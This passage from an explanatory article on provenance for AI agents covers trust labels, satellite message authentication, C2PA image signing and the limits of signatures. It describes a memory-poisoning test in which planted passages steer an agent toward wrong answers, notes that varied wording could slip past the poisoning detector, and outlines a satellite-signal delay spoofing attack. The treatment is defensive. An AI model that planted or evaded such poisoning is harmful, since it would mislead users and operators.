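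Both rules can also reject good evidence. Drivers' texts and news articles come from outside, so an agent that treats all outside material as untrusted would not close a route based on them, even if ten drivers had separately seen the barrier. The rule gives a conclusion the trust level of its least trusted input, regardless of how many reports agree. For the flood agent, a sensible policy would let outside reports raise the estimated probability of a closure but require the dispatcher's approval before an ambulance changes its route.

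Information-flow systems call such an approval an endorsement, a deliberate step that raises a label. The agent could also have the model write the note again from trusted material alone. If the gauge and the map justify the closure without the articles, the new note is trusted.

### Signing data at the point of capture

All these records begin when data reaches the agent. If somebody feeds a false signal into a robot's antenna, the software will sign and log it like any other reading. The sensor or transmitter therefore has to authenticate the data before it reaches the agent.

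Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, lets receivers check the origin of the messages in which each satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock settings. With each message it sends a short code, calculated from the message and a secret key, and it publishes the key about half a minute later. The receiver uses the key to recalculate the code, and if the two codes match, the message is genuine. A forger can't use the published key, because receivers reject any code that arrives after its key has become public. To check the key, the receiver applies a one-way function to it, which must produce an earlier key in the same series. The series leads back to a key that the operator has signed. The receiver also needs a roughly correct clock, or an attacker could make it accept an old code as a new one.

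The code authenticates the message but not its arrival time. A receiver works out its position from arrival times, and a delay of one microsecond corresponds to 300 metres of distance. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a different delay for each satellite, which moves a delivery robot's estimated position while every code remains valid. The robot therefore still has to compare the satellite position with its wheel sensors, as in the innovation test.

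The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a similar standard for photographs, video and sound. A camera that follows it calculates a fingerprint of the image, adds details such as the device and the time, and signs them together. An editing program can add its own signed entry, which refers to the original and lists the changes. The result is much like a PROV record that travels with the file. If the bridge camera sends a picture from last year's flood, an agent that checks the signed date can reject it.

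But a camera will sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake picture. Many genuine pictures have no signature, because older cameras don't add one and many websites remove it on upload, so an agent can't assume an unsigned picture is fake. The signature also covers only the image. Once a vision model has captioned frame 881, the signature can't show that the caption is right, and an auditor can use the signature only if the agent has kept the frame.

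### What a valid record leaves open

A signature shows who issued a report and that nobody has changed it since. However, *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) points out that "a false claim can be correctly signed". For example, a driver who signs "The bridge is shut" may have mistaken a parked lorry for a barrier.

Saidi's own system, MutMem, illustrates how little the signature contributes to accuracy. It keeps suspicious text in memory but attaches a signed label, and its search avoids text labelled as probable poison. In a test with 100 questions, an attacker planted passages that supported wrong answers. When the search did not use the labels, planted text appeared among the top five results for 94 questions, and the agent answered 40% correctly. Using the labels kept planted text out of the top five for every question and raised accuracy to 65%.

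The improvement came from the detector that chose the labels, and the signatures only protect the labels from later tampering. The detector looks for several passages from one session that begin with the same unusual, question-like wording, so it might miss an attacker who varied the wording. Saidi designed the system and reviewed its answers himself, so the result needs independent confirmation.

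A record can be false even if nobody tampers with it. An outlet that rewrites an agency story may present it as its own reporting and sign it under its own name. Bara points out that anyone who benefits from appearing independent has a reason to hide a shared source. The signature prevents the outlet from later denying that it published the article, but doesn't reveal the omission. Records can also be incomplete through oversight. If the second agent phones the police and its software logs only written inputs, its summary will appear to have no source.

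Even a complete and accurate record doesn't establish that two reports are independent. Suppose two river gauges have separate readings and histories, but a surveyor set both against the same misplaced height mark. An agent that sees two separate evidence roots will treat the gauges' errors as independent and underestimate the variance of its combined estimate. The lineage would show the common cause only if somebody had recorded the height mark as an input.

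Bara therefore distinguishes several levels of information about reports. An agent can use an authenticated list of roots to identify which reports share a recorded origin, but not to determine how strongly their errors are correlated. With a full derivation graph, it can also identify when a new report comes entirely from reports it already has. To weight reports using either record, the agent still needs an estimate of how strong the dependence is.

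Links between documents also don't record the evidence that a model's weights can add to a summary. Bara notes that we can be sure a summary adds nothing only if we assume that the weights contain no further information about the question. A PROV record can list the model and its version among the things used to produce the summary. A reader can then tell that two summaries came from the same model, and so may contain the same error, but not what the weights contributed to either.

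### Storage, delay and privacy

Signing takes very little time compared with running a language model. In MemLineage, storing a signed note took 214 microseconds and checking one took 82, while Ouyang and Hou put a typical call to a large model at a tenth of a second to a second. In MutMem, each signed change to a memory took 4.9 milliseconds and 966 bytes. This time and storage are negligible for an agent that writes a few hundred notes a day.

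Storage and computing time matter more for sensors. At MutMem's rates, signed records for a year of readings from ten gauges, each reporting once a second, would fill about 305 gigabytes and take nearly 18 days of computing. The operator could instead sign one record for each minute of readings from all ten gauges, which would cut both figures by a factor of 600. The original data usually take far more space than the records. A camera that saves 30 one-megabyte frames a second fills 2.6 terabytes a day, so most operators would keep only the frames that support a stored belief and could not re-examine the others.

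Finding derivations is slower than signing them. A judge that estimates each parent's influence needs an extra language-model call for every note. Reading the main model's attention instead avoids that call but works only with open models.

The log may also slow down as it grows. MemLineage took 16 microseconds to prove that an entry belonged to a log of 16 entries, and 299 microseconds for a log of 256. Ouyang and Hou say that the time grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, but in these measurements it grew slightly faster than the number of entries. If that continued, one proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second. The structure of the log allows much faster proofs, so better software could probably remove this delay.

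Privacy is harder to reconcile with complete records. A log that links each belief to a driver's message also shows where he was and when. The operator can replace his name with a code, but must keep the key if anyone is to withdraw his reports later. An outside auditor may need to know only that two reports have different roots. Bara mentions the possibility of proving this without revealing the roots, but leaves it as an open problem.

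Permanent records also conflict with requests to forget. In MemLineage, the log holds fingerprints of notes rather than their text, so an operator can erase a note's content and keep the proof that the note existed. Saidi's system doesn't allow ordinary deletion of any memory. If Alice asked the agent to forget her door code, the operator could comply only by erasing the agent's entire memory.
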